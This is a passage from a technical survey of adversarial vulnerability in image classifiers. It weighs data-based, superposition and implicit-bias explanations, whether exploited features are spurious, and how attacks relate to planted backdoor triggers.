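Networks vulnerable to the same perturbation usually share a training method as well as a dataset, so the shared vulnerability doesn't show which of the two causes it. Ilyas and colleagues attributed it mainly to faint patterns in the data that predict the label. Other researchers have put more weight on the learning method, the way networks store features, or the solutions gradient descent tends to reach. The answer matters for adversarial training because a vulnerability that comes from the network might be fixable without giving up any predictive pattern.

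### Other ways of learning from the same images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph and different representations to different photographs. Masked image modelling hides patches of a photograph and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. After each kind of training, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representation to measure how much information about the class the representation contained.

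To build a dataset of non-robust features, they took an unrelated photograph for each training image and altered it, by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm, until a standardly trained supervised network represented the two alike. They gave the altered photograph the training image's label. To build a dataset of robust features, they used an adversarially trained network and did not limit the alteration.

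A method's score is its accuracy after training on one of these datasets, divided by its accuracy after training on ordinary images. The cross-paradigm score is the lowest score among the four methods:

| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

By that definition the last score should be lower still, since the group lists 0.074 for contrastive learning on Tiny-ImageNet. The same non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one learning method. They compared these features to backdoors, meaningless patterns that an attacker plants in training images to trigger a chosen label.

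An obvious objection is that the non-robust features came from a supervised network, which gave supervised learning an advantage. The group therefore also extracted features from networks trained by the other three methods. In the fullest version of this test, the altered images started as random noise, and the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
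|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method did best with its own features, although the masked-image network's lead was only half a percentage point. The supervised column is the most informative, because supervised learning has the labels and could use any pattern that predicts them. Its accuracy never exceeded 18.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. But noise is a poor starting point for this test, because Kumano and colleagues had found that supervised networks learned nothing about CIFAR-10 from perturbed noise, even when the perturbations came from another supervised network. When the images started as photographs, the contrastive features gave 22.2% with supervised learning and 41.8% with contrastive learning, a smaller gap than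 with noise.

The main comparison has another weakness. In the non-robust dataset, the visible photograph is unrelated to the label, and the perturbation accounts for only about a thousandth of the variation in pixel values. A network trained to fill in missing patches gains almost nothing by representing such a faint pattern. In the robust dataset, the alteration has no size limit, so the visible content can match the label. The low scores may therefore show only that methods that train without labels ignore faint patterns in these images, not that the patterns fail to predict the label. The comparison with backdoors is also imperfect, because a planted pattern does not occur in ordinary photographs, while the patterns in the relabelling experiments helped networks classify such photographs.

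The group's transfer results are stronger evidence that the learning method affects which fragile patterns a network uses. Attacks transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that the gap is not absolute. Attacking the contrastive loss lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simpler attack, which pushed the image's representation away from its original position, lowered it to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

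These findings fit a modified version of the data-based account. The data may contain many fragile patterns that predict the label, and the learning method may determine which of them a network learns.

### Small parts of meaningful patterns

A perturbation can look like noise and still alter something meaningful. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, recognisable patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. An attack could overwrite that texture without changing the dog's outline. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to the visible object.

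To tell these apart, they trained networks on random-target and fixed-target datasets, in which mainly non-robust features predict the label correctly, and tested them on images in which only robust features should be informative. They made each test image by altering a random photograph until an adversarially trained network represented it similarly to an image chosen from the original test set. If non-robust features had no connection with robust ones, the networks should do no better than guessing on these images.

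| Test images | Standard training | Random-target training | Fixed-target training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.1% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10, robust features only | 56.3–79.9% | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet, nine classes, ordinary | 94.8% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet, nine classes, robust features only | 47.2–76.3% | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ranges cover adversarially trained networks with $\ell_2$ budgets from 1/16 to 1.

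Most of the networks did better than guessing, but the evidence is modest. The leak that Goh measured could explain the random-target results on CIFAR-10, since his ten robust linear features gave 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images. Fixed targets rule out that explanation, but the networks then scored only one to four points above the 10% expected by chance.

The ImageNet figures look stronger, at about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing evenly among nine classes. But these are the same broad classes as in Restricted ImageNet, where dogs could make up more than half the images. If the test set was that uneven, 11.1% is the wrong baseline. The test images may also contain some non-robust features, because a network trained to withstand a budget of 1/16, or about 0.3 brightness levels per pixel value, can still rely on very fine detail.

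Springer and colleagues also found that standard networks share more with slightly robust networks than with each other. A standard network correctly classified 58.3% of test images made from another standard network's features, but 79.9% of those made from the features of a network trained with a budget of 1/16. Accuracy was highest at a budget of 1/32. Similarly, targeted attacks on a standard network rarely transferred, while those on a network trained with a budget of about 1/16 transferred much more often.

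A little adversarial training therefore seems to remove features specific to one network and leave the shared ones. Crawford and colleagues later found that attacks within the smallest budgets were mostly bugs. This is consistent with the pattern here, since training at such budgets would suppress those bugs first.

The proposal is compatible with the data-based account, because the texture of a dog's nose is in the data. The added claim is that the exploited patterns may be part of the object, which would make them core features even though they are fragile.

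### How small overlaps add up

The data-based account largely leaves out how a network stores the features it has learned. A layer with 100 units has 100 dimensions, so it can hold at most 100 feature directions at right angles to one another. It can hold many more through superposition, in which the directions overlap slightly. This works well as long as only a few features are present in any one image.

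Suppose a layer represents feature $i$ by a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and the feature is present with strength $a_i$. The layer's state is then $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading feature $j$ from it gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

The sum on the right is interference, a false signal from other features whose directions overlap with $v_j$.

For example, the layer might have 100 dimensions and represent a "dog" feature and 400 others. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so we can assume that each of the 400 overlaps with "dog" by 0.1 or −0.1. If a photograph without a dog contains four of the other features at their full strength of 1, the interference is at most 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 removes it.

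An attacker can now change each of the 400 features by 0.05, raising those with positive overlap and lowering those with negative overlap. Each change adds only 0.005 to the reading, but together they add 2, twice the reading from a real dog. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument about small changes to many pixels.

The change has a length of $0.05 \times \sqrt{400} = 1$. If the attacker changed only the "dog" feature, the reading would rise by only 1. The best $\ell_2$ attack of this length changes "dog" by 0.45 and each of the other features by 0.045, which raises the reading by 2.24. Four-fifths of its squared length lies in features that have nothing to do with dogs, which could be why perturbations look like noise. But the largest change is to the dog feature, so a new network could learn something about dogs from such perturbations.

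### Changing superposition and robustness in a toy model

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this mechanism in a model with 100 input features and 20 hidden units. The model compresses the input to $h = Wx$ and reconstructs it as $\max(0, W^\top h + b)$. The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so their overlaps can be measured directly. Each represented feature has a column of length about 1, so the sum of the squared lengths divided by 20 gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition.

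The experiment varied the amount of superposition by training 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features interfere less often, so the models represented more of them. The attack could change an input by up to 10% of the average input length to increase the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions.

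They then intervened in the other direction by training new models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. In one pair they examined closely, the standard model had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

The first intervention also changes the data, because when features are rarer, each input contains fewer of them on average. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the models look less vulnerable, which would hide part of the effect. The adversarially trained models provide a partial check, because the amount of superposition changes while the data stay the same. These models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so either the arrangement of overlaps also matters or adversarial training helps in some other way too.

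Real networks are harder to study because nobody knows their complete list of features. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of possible features and reconstruct a layer's activity from a few of them at a time. A layer with more superposition should be harder to reconstruct. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

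Adversarial images also activated more dictionary features. In the last stage of the network, the average number rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack raised it only to 128.

This evidence is indirect, because reduced superposition may not be the only change that makes reconstruction easier, although Gorton and Lewis could think of no other. An adversarially trained network may discard fine detail, and simpler activity is easier to reconstruct whether or not the feature directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition in ResNet18 while holding everything else fixed, so the experiment cannot measure how much of a real network's vulnerability superposition causes.

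### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposes that adversarially trained models have less superposition because they discard non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model, again with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but chose in advance which features would be robust. The 30 robust features had an amplitude of 6.0 and the 70 non-robust features an amplitude of 0.2.

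The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest levels, where each feature was present 12% or 10% of the time, the standard model dropped none.

The match is exact, but the amplitudes nearly guarantee it. Elimadi set the attack budget to 10% of the average input length, and the strong features determine almost all of that length. When each feature is present 10% of the time, the budget is about 0.9. No non-robust feature can exceed an amplitude of 0.2, and the 70 together typically have a length of about 0.5. An attack can therefore erase or reverse every non-robust feature in an input at once. Keeping these features also does little to reduce the loss. Because the loss squares each error, missing a feature of amplitude 0.2 adds about 900 times less to it than missing one of amplitude 6.0.

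The model also has no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here only means faint. The result still shows how both accounts can be true. The data determine which features are faint, and adversarial training removes them from the network, which leaves fewer features to overlap.

Elimadi also ran a version in which all features had the same amplitude, so faintness could not explain which ones were dropped. Adversarial training again dropped more features than standard training, and mostly those that interfered more with the others. But these tests covered only sparsity levels at which the two kinds of training differed. Both models dropped most features when features were present more often, and kept them all when features were very rare.

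### How the data shape the overlaps

If each network arranged its overlapping features by chance, an attack that exploited one network's arrangement would fail on another. Transfer between networks is therefore a hard test for any explanation based on superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied transfer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a task where they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. Each input contains separate evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

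A linear network first compresses the evidence with a matrix $W_e$ and then scores each class $c$ with a direction $w_c$. The best $\ell_2$ attack from class $j$ to class $k$ satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

It changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, including classes unrelated to $j$ or $k$. PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. A close match is expected, because for a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. Stronger evidence came from networks with as many hidden dimensions as classes, which kept the classes at right angles. In these networks, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

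The group then varied which classes tended to have evidence at the same time, and trained several networks with different seeds on each version of the data:

| Evidence for different classes | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5% |
| Appears in pairs | 33% |
| Appears together in a fixed cyclic pattern | 98% |

Networks reduce interference between features that often appear together, so a strong pattern in the data leaves them little freedom in how they arrange the directions. When the evidence was independent, networks with different seeds arranged the directions differently, and attacks rarely transferred between them. All evidence counts equally in this model, so the data have no non-robust features in the sense of faint patterns, but whether the networks share a weakness still depends on the data.

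For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers (image classifiers that process an image as a sequence of patches) with a narrow layer added before the final scores. They measured how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and correlated these changes with the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer to 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

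Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions for ten classes, so something other than overlap in the last layer must have made those networks vulnerable, possibly overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure. Networks can also compress their representations without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

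### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

Some vulnerability arises without any overlap between features. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. There are $d$ training inputs, and input $i$ is $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. Half the inputs are labeled $+1$ and half $-1$. The network has one hidden unit per input, and each unit's output counts for or against $+1$ according to that input's label.

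Write $s_j$ for coordinate $j$ divided by $\sqrt d$. Consider two possible choices for the hidden units:

$$\text{robust: } \max(0,\, 2s_j - 1) \qquad\qquad \text{fragile: } \max(0,\, s_j)$$

On a training input, the matching unit has $s_j = 1$ and outputs 1 in both networks. All other units output 0, so both networks classify every training input correctly.

An attacker can change the prediction for an input with label $+1$ by adding $4/\sqrt d$ to each of the $d/2$ coordinates that belong to the opposite class. In the fragile network, each of the matching units then outputs $4/d$, for a total of 2, which lowers the network's score from 1 to −1. In the robust network these units stay off, because $8/d - 1$ is negative when $d > 8$. The attack has length $2\sqrt 2 \approx 2.8$ for every $d$, while the robust network withstands any change shorter than $\sqrt d/2$, which is about 27.7 for an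 input with 3,072 coordinates, like a CIFAR-10 image.

Standard training favours the fragile network because its weights are smaller. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent with very small steps, once it classifies all the training data correctly, approaches a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

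where $N_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's score for input $x_i$. The theorems cover two-layer networks with the usual classification losses. For nearly perpendicular training inputs, Vardi and colleagues proved that every such stationary point is fragile, whatever the width of the network. A single perturbation fools it on all the training inputs, up to a change of sign, and points along

$$\sum_i y_i\, x_i$$

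This is the training set with one class added and the other subtracted, much like the mixture Kumano and colleagues later found in perturbations.

The proof covers only small training sets, of roughly $\sqrt d$ inputs if the inputs are random. In experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs, perturbations along the same direction, much shorter than $\sqrt d$, still fooled the networks on at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

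### An attack along an average of real features

Those results concern training inputs, whose labels a network could have memorised. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended them to new inputs. Their data come in $k$ clusters, each with a mean $\mu_q$ of length $\sqrt d$ and a label $y_q$, and the means are nearly perpendicular. A robust network exists that classifies almost every new input correctly and needs a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$ to change its answer. Gradient descent also reaches a network that is accurate on new inputs. But if both labels have a fair share of the clusters, a perturbation with a length on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$ fools this network on almost every input. The direction is

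$$u = \sum_{q=1}^{k} y_q\, \mu_q$$

Frei and colleagues proved that this direction also predicts the label, since the sign of $u^\top x$ gives the correct class for nearly all inputs. The attack therefore exploits a useful, non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. Because the attack depends only on the data distribution, it works on every network that this kind of training could produce, which explains why it transfers between them in this setting.

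Suppose 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions have perpendicular means of length 100, and half the clusters have each label. Any two means are about 141 apart, so if we ignore the variation within clusters, a classifier that assigns an input to the nearest mean could withstand perturbations of up to about 70. A linear classifier that uses $u^\top x$ fails at 10, because an attacker can move the input by 1 along each of the 100 means, away from those of its own class and towards those of the other. The perturbed input is still far from any real example of the opposite class.

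In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the weak features is fragile because each weak feature is fragile, whereas here the individual features can be robust. A unit that responds only to one cluster, as in the robust network above, has a correlation of about 0.10 with the label. A perturbation of length 15 reduces this only to about 0.07, because the unit for the correct cluster stays on and the others stay off. The averaged feature $u^\top x$ has a correlation of 1 with the label, which falls to −0.5 under attack.

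Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, when the clusters are perpendicular, gradient descent gives every hidden unit for the positive class nearly the same weights, an evenly weighted sum of the positive cluster means. The weights for the negative class are likewise a sum of the negative cluster means. Training doesn't separate the clusters within a class because the labels don't distinguish them. The resulting network fails under perturbations about $\sqrt k$ times shorter than those a robust network could withstand.

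The proof requires the dimension $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that means 10 billion dimensions, up to a constant, which is far more than a typical image has. The proof also assumes that the second layer is fixed and that the starting weights are very small. In a simulation, though, the same averaging appeared with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions.

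If averaging causes the problem, labels that identify the clusters should help, and *Feature Averaging* proves that they do in this model. With these labels, gradient descent gives each cluster its own units, and merging the cluster predictions back into two classes produces a classifier whose robustness is within a constant factor of the best possible. The labels alone don't guarantee this, because some fragile networks also predict the clusters perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't end up at those networks.

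The researchers tested the same idea on real images by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A network trained on all ten classes, with its outputs combined into the two groups afterwards, was more robust than one trained only on the two groups. The result was similar for handwritten digits grouped into odd and even. This supports the theory, but networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes are still very easy to attack. More detailed labels might reduce their vulnerability further, or much of it might have another cause.

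### The remaining disagreement

Most of these accounts describe how a network comes to use a fragile pattern in the data, but they differ from the data-based account on whether the pattern itself is fragile. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with those of other features. Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as a function of the input, so by their definition the two networks use different features. The robust and fragile units in Vardi and colleagues' example are also different functions, although both detect the same training input.

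The choice of definition does not settle whether robustness requires a loss of clean accuracy. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable, so no change to the network or its training can avoid that loss. In the cluster models, a robust network is just as accurate as the fragile one, and the training method is the only reason it isn't learned. Both kinds of model contain useful, non-robust features, so the relabelling experiments cannot show which kind real images resemble more.

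The model of Tsipras and colleagues predicts a drop in clean accuracy like the one Mądry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. The drop could also mean that a robust and accurate network exists but adversarial training is an inefficient way to find it.

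## Are the features that attacks exploit spurious?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Whether this is a real loss depends on which features the network stops using. Spurious features would have failed in new settings anyway, but the test set can't show this because its images come from the same source as the training images. If the network stops using core features, it loses sound evidence. Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability to features that generalise well and did not call them spurious, although they tested this mainly on new images of the same kind.

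The step from "fragile" to "spurious" is common all the same, partly because researchers use the words loosely. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists competing definitions of a shortcut, a near-synonym for a spurious feature that a network relies on. One definition depends on failure in new settings. Another covers any feature that breaks under adversarial attack, which makes every non-robust feature a shortcut by definition. Bell and Wang found a similar mixture when they sorted 287 machine-learning papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation:

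| Objection | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not generalise | 126 (44%) |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Using it does harm | 80 (28%) |
| A human would not use it | 53 (18%) |
| It is not causal | 12 (4%) |

If "spurious" means that people would not use a pattern, then any pattern they cannot see is spurious, but it may still generalise well. The claim that a pattern will fail at the next hospital applies a different standard from the claim that no radiologist would use it, so it needs separate evidence.

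### The same attack, with two verdicts

An attack depends on the network and its training data, but whether a feature is spurious also depends on where the network is used.

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using two measurements, the fine texture of the coat and the fine texture of the carpet behind the animal. In the training data, each measurement has a mean of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The best classifier gives the two equal weight, so an $\ell_2$ attack moves both by the same amount.

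If cats and dogs appear on the same carpets in deployment as in training, the classifier that uses both coat and carpet is 92% accurate, and one that uses only the coat is 84% accurate. If each carpet is equally likely to appear with either animal, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 71%, while the second's stays at 84%. The carpet is spurious only in the second case. The training data, the classifier and the attack are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the attack which deployment we are in.

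In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Buckner questioned the assumption that the patterns that attacks exploit must be either real or noise. He argued that they could also be artefacts, which are regular effects of the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the Doppler effect can make a naive listener think that a passing train's horn changes its note, but weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate how fast something is approaching. An artefact can mislead or inform, depending on whether the user understands where it comes from. Buckner therefore saw drawbacks to discarding the features that people can't interpret, and dangers in using them naively.

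Ordinary photographs contain predictive detail that people cannot see. An extreme high-pass filter removes all but the finest detail and leaves images that look plain grey. Networks trained and tested on these images still reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The images were not adversarially perturbed, so the predictive patterns must already be in the photographs.

Some researchers who study distribution shift took this result as a warning that networks rely on superficial statistics, which work on the test set but may fail after deployment. They saw adversarial examples as a special case of this familiar problem. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the high-frequency result complemented their own. They agreed that small $\ell_p$ perturbations are only a small part of what a model should withstand, and expected broader tests to reveal more non-robust features. But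 the 50% figure shows only that the fine detail is useful on ordinary test images, not whether it would still predict the class elsewhere.

### What corrupted images can show

The direct test of whether a feature is spurious is to change the setting and see whether the feature still predicts the label. But a feature can fail this test for two reasons, and only the first makes it spurious. Its link to the class may change, as when a classifier that uses grass to recognize cows is shown a cow on a beach. Or the change may destroy the feature in the image, as when blurring a photograph of a dog erases the grain of its coat, even though dogs still have that grain.

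Random noise shows how easily the two get mixed up. Take a linear feature with weights $a$, scaled to variance one as in Goh's analysis. If noise with standard deviation $s$ affects every pixel value independently, the noise in the feature has a standard deviation of

$$s\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

This is Goh's fragility under an $\ell_2$ attack, with $s$ in place of the attack's size. A feature that is more fragile under attack is therefore also noisier on a grainy image, whether it is core or spurious. For example, suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label and the ratio is 15. An attack of size 0.1 reduces the correlation to −0.6, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value reduces it to about 0.5. Neither result depends on whether the feature would still predict the label in another hospital or country.

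Mouton and colleagues used corruptions of this kind to study five classification tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. They first repeated the random-target experiment with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The new networks' balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue images) and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), compared with 11% and 50% for guessing. Medical images therefore seem to contain useful non-robust features, although random targets also allow some robust features to leak in.

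They then compared standard and adversarial training on the original test images and on versions altered by blur, noise, contrast changes, JPEG compression and other corruptions:

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, original | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), original | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

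Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the original images by 10 to 12 points in these two tasks and raised it on the corrupted ones by 21 to 33 points. On corrupted retinal scans, the standard network was barely better than guessing among the four classes. On most tasks, networks trained only on non-robust features were also just slightly better than chance on corrupted images.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that non-robust features help on familiar data but reduce accuracy when the data change. However, they tested artificial corruptions, several of which directly disturb fine detail. The result is good evidence against relying on these features if a new clinic's images will be blurred or noisy. It is much weaker evidence for a clinic with different patients, where fine detail might be intact and still informative. The group suggested testing on independently collected data next. They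 also noted that training with the corruptions, which they did not try, might narrow the gap.

PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. Adversarial training did not give the best accuracy on its corrupted images, and the network trained only on non-robust features did well on them despite having almost no accuracy under attack. A classifier can therefore be extremely fragile under adversarial perturbations and still withstand other changes to the image. Goh's mixtures may explain this, since one pattern can make a classifier fragile while another makes it accurate.

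Average accuracy over many corruptions also depends on how many of each kind are included. Adversarial training tends to help against corruptions that change fine and medium detail, but it has reduced accuracy under simulated fog, which changes coarse patterns, from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Natural changes of setting provide less evidence. On the newer CIFAR-10.1 test set, the fixed-target network of Ilyas and colleagues lost no accuracy, while the random-target network lost about eight points. This is mild evidence that non-robust features are not spurious, but the new test set was meant to resemble the old one, so many spurious features would also still predict its labels.

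### When a robust network does better

If non-robust features are sometimes unreliable, they might mislead a network even on an unaltered photograph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They sorted the images by whether a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, classified them correctly:

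| Set | Standard network | Robust network | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 66.14% |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 10.00% |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 4.28% |
| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 19.57% |

In their account, non-robust features give the standard network the right answer on the "spurious" images and the wrong one on the "jammed" images. But these names are already interpretations. An image is called spurious because only the standard network classified it correctly, which doesn't test whether the features it used would fail in a different setting. If non-robust features were responsible for both sets, they helped on 5,002 images and hurt on 2,140, much as a good but imperfect feature would.

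Zhang and colleagues then applied a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. At one filter strength, the standard network's accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the jammed images and fell from 100% to 85.1% on the common images. At a stronger setting, accuracy on the spurious images fell from 100% to 23.7%. The researchers took the improvement on the jammed images as evidence that fine detail had been misleading the network.

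The way the images were chosen would produce some recovery by itself. The standard network started with 0% accuracy on the jammed images and 100% on the spurious ones, so its accuracy could only rise on the first group and fall on the second. Suppose 16% of all images were so difficult that each network's answer was a coin toss, independent of the other's, and that any slight change to an image meant a new toss. About 4% of all images would then be jammed. After the change, half of these would recover and half of the difficult "spurious" images would fail, even though no features were misleading.

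A good control would replace the robust network with a second standard network of about the same accuracy. If images that only the second network got right recovered just as often under the filter, robustness would not explain the recovery. The filter could also be tested on images that both networks got wrong, although these are probably harder. Zhang and colleagues report filtering results only for the jammed, spurious and common sets, so it is unclear how much of the 31.8% comes from selection. The standard network's average confidence was lower on the jammed images (52%) than on the spurious ones (66%), which fits the idea that many jammed images were close calls.

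The filter corrected about 680 jammed images but caused errors on more than 4,900 common ones. The fine detail therefore helped the standard network far more often than it hurt, though some of the new errors may have occurred because the network had never trained on filtered images.

The researchers also tested whether the misleading fine detail in an adversarial image would work in other images. When they combined it with the coarse content of an ordinary image, the standard network gave the result the adversarial image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. To check the method, they separated and recombined the detail and coarse content of a single adversarial image, and the network made the same mistake in 99.9% of cases. They concluded that the detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the rest of its own image.

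This is evidence against spurious features that have the same meaning on any image, such as a scanner's noise pattern, because they should have carried over more often. But both networks had classified the common images correctly, so it may have been hard to make them misclassify those images at all. Combining the detail with difficult images would have been a more sensitive test.

Cropping 2% from the edges of the photographs and resizing them also changed which ones were jammed. In a run that tracked individual images, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images stopped being jammed and 873 others became jammed. Zhang and colleagues call this a paradox, because each case is fragile but the total barely changes. The coin-toss model predicts this too, since new tosses change which images are jammed but not the expected number.

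The jammed images also differed between networks. For any two architectures, the images jammed in both usually made up less than 15% of those jammed in either. If a spurious pattern in the photographs were the main cause, we would expect more overlap. Zhang and colleagues likewise concluded that jamming depends strongly on the model.

### Attacks on a planted shortcut

Researchers can avoid guessing which features are spurious by planting one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck, using a 0 for every car and a 1 for every truck. Either half of the image was enough for nearly full accuracy, and a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4%. Networks trained on the joined images reached 100% but used only the digits, since shuffling the photographs between the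 classes had no effect on their predictions.

The group then computed a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a network on many images. Of its $\ell_2$ budget, 99.3% fell on the half with the digit, so the attack targeted the feature that the network relied on. Whether that feature is spurious depends on the task. The digit is irrelevant to recognising vehicles but is the core feature for reading digits, and the attack would be the same in both cases.

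Shah and colleagues suggested that spurious features tend to be simple. If so, networks would prefer them and attacks would often exploit them. In their synthetic data, networks strongly preferred a simple feature that was right 95% of the time to more complex ones that were always right. The claim that spurious features in real images are simple remains a hypothesis.

A backdoor trigger is a clearer case of a spurious feature, because it is connected with the attacker's chosen class only in the altered training images. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) ran untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, on networks with a backdoor. The networks assigned at least 40% of the resulting images to the attacker's chosen class, about four times as many as an even spread over ten classes would give. The perturbed images also activated many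 of the same units as images with the trigger did.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes two earlier studies. One found the same bias towards the trigger's class. The other attacked images that already contained the trigger. These attacks needed many more steps to change the network's answer and often restored the original class, which suggests that the perturbation was cancelling the trigger.

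But the overlap doesn't always appear. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), untargeted PGD on ResNet-18 networks with several types of trigger produced wrong answers spread over many classes, and the trigger's class was among the least common. Differences in the triggers or in training could explain why the results differ. PGD makes changes that raise the loss within a set budget, and a small budget may not allow a change large enough to imitate a bold trigger. The paper also points out that even a targeted attack that reaches the trigger's class may do so without imitating the trigger.

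Attacks on backdoored networks can point along the planted spurious feature, but they can also leave it unused, even though the network has certainly learned it. A planted spurious feature can even make a network harder to attack, as Moayeri and colleagues found when they tied colours to the CIFAR-10 classes in both the training and test images.

### Patterns in a handful of images

In backdoor experiments, researchers plant the trigger on purpose, usually in many images. Real datasets may contain similar patterns by accident, and a network might learn one from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class. They used handwritten digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, each with at least 50,000 training images. They then added the pattern to test images and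 counted how often the network's probability for that class rose by more than a set amount.

Altering one to three training images was enough to produce a clear effect when the pattern of random pixel values was strong. Random patterns spread over the whole image generally had more influence than small marks in one place. Ordinary test accuracy changed only slightly, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

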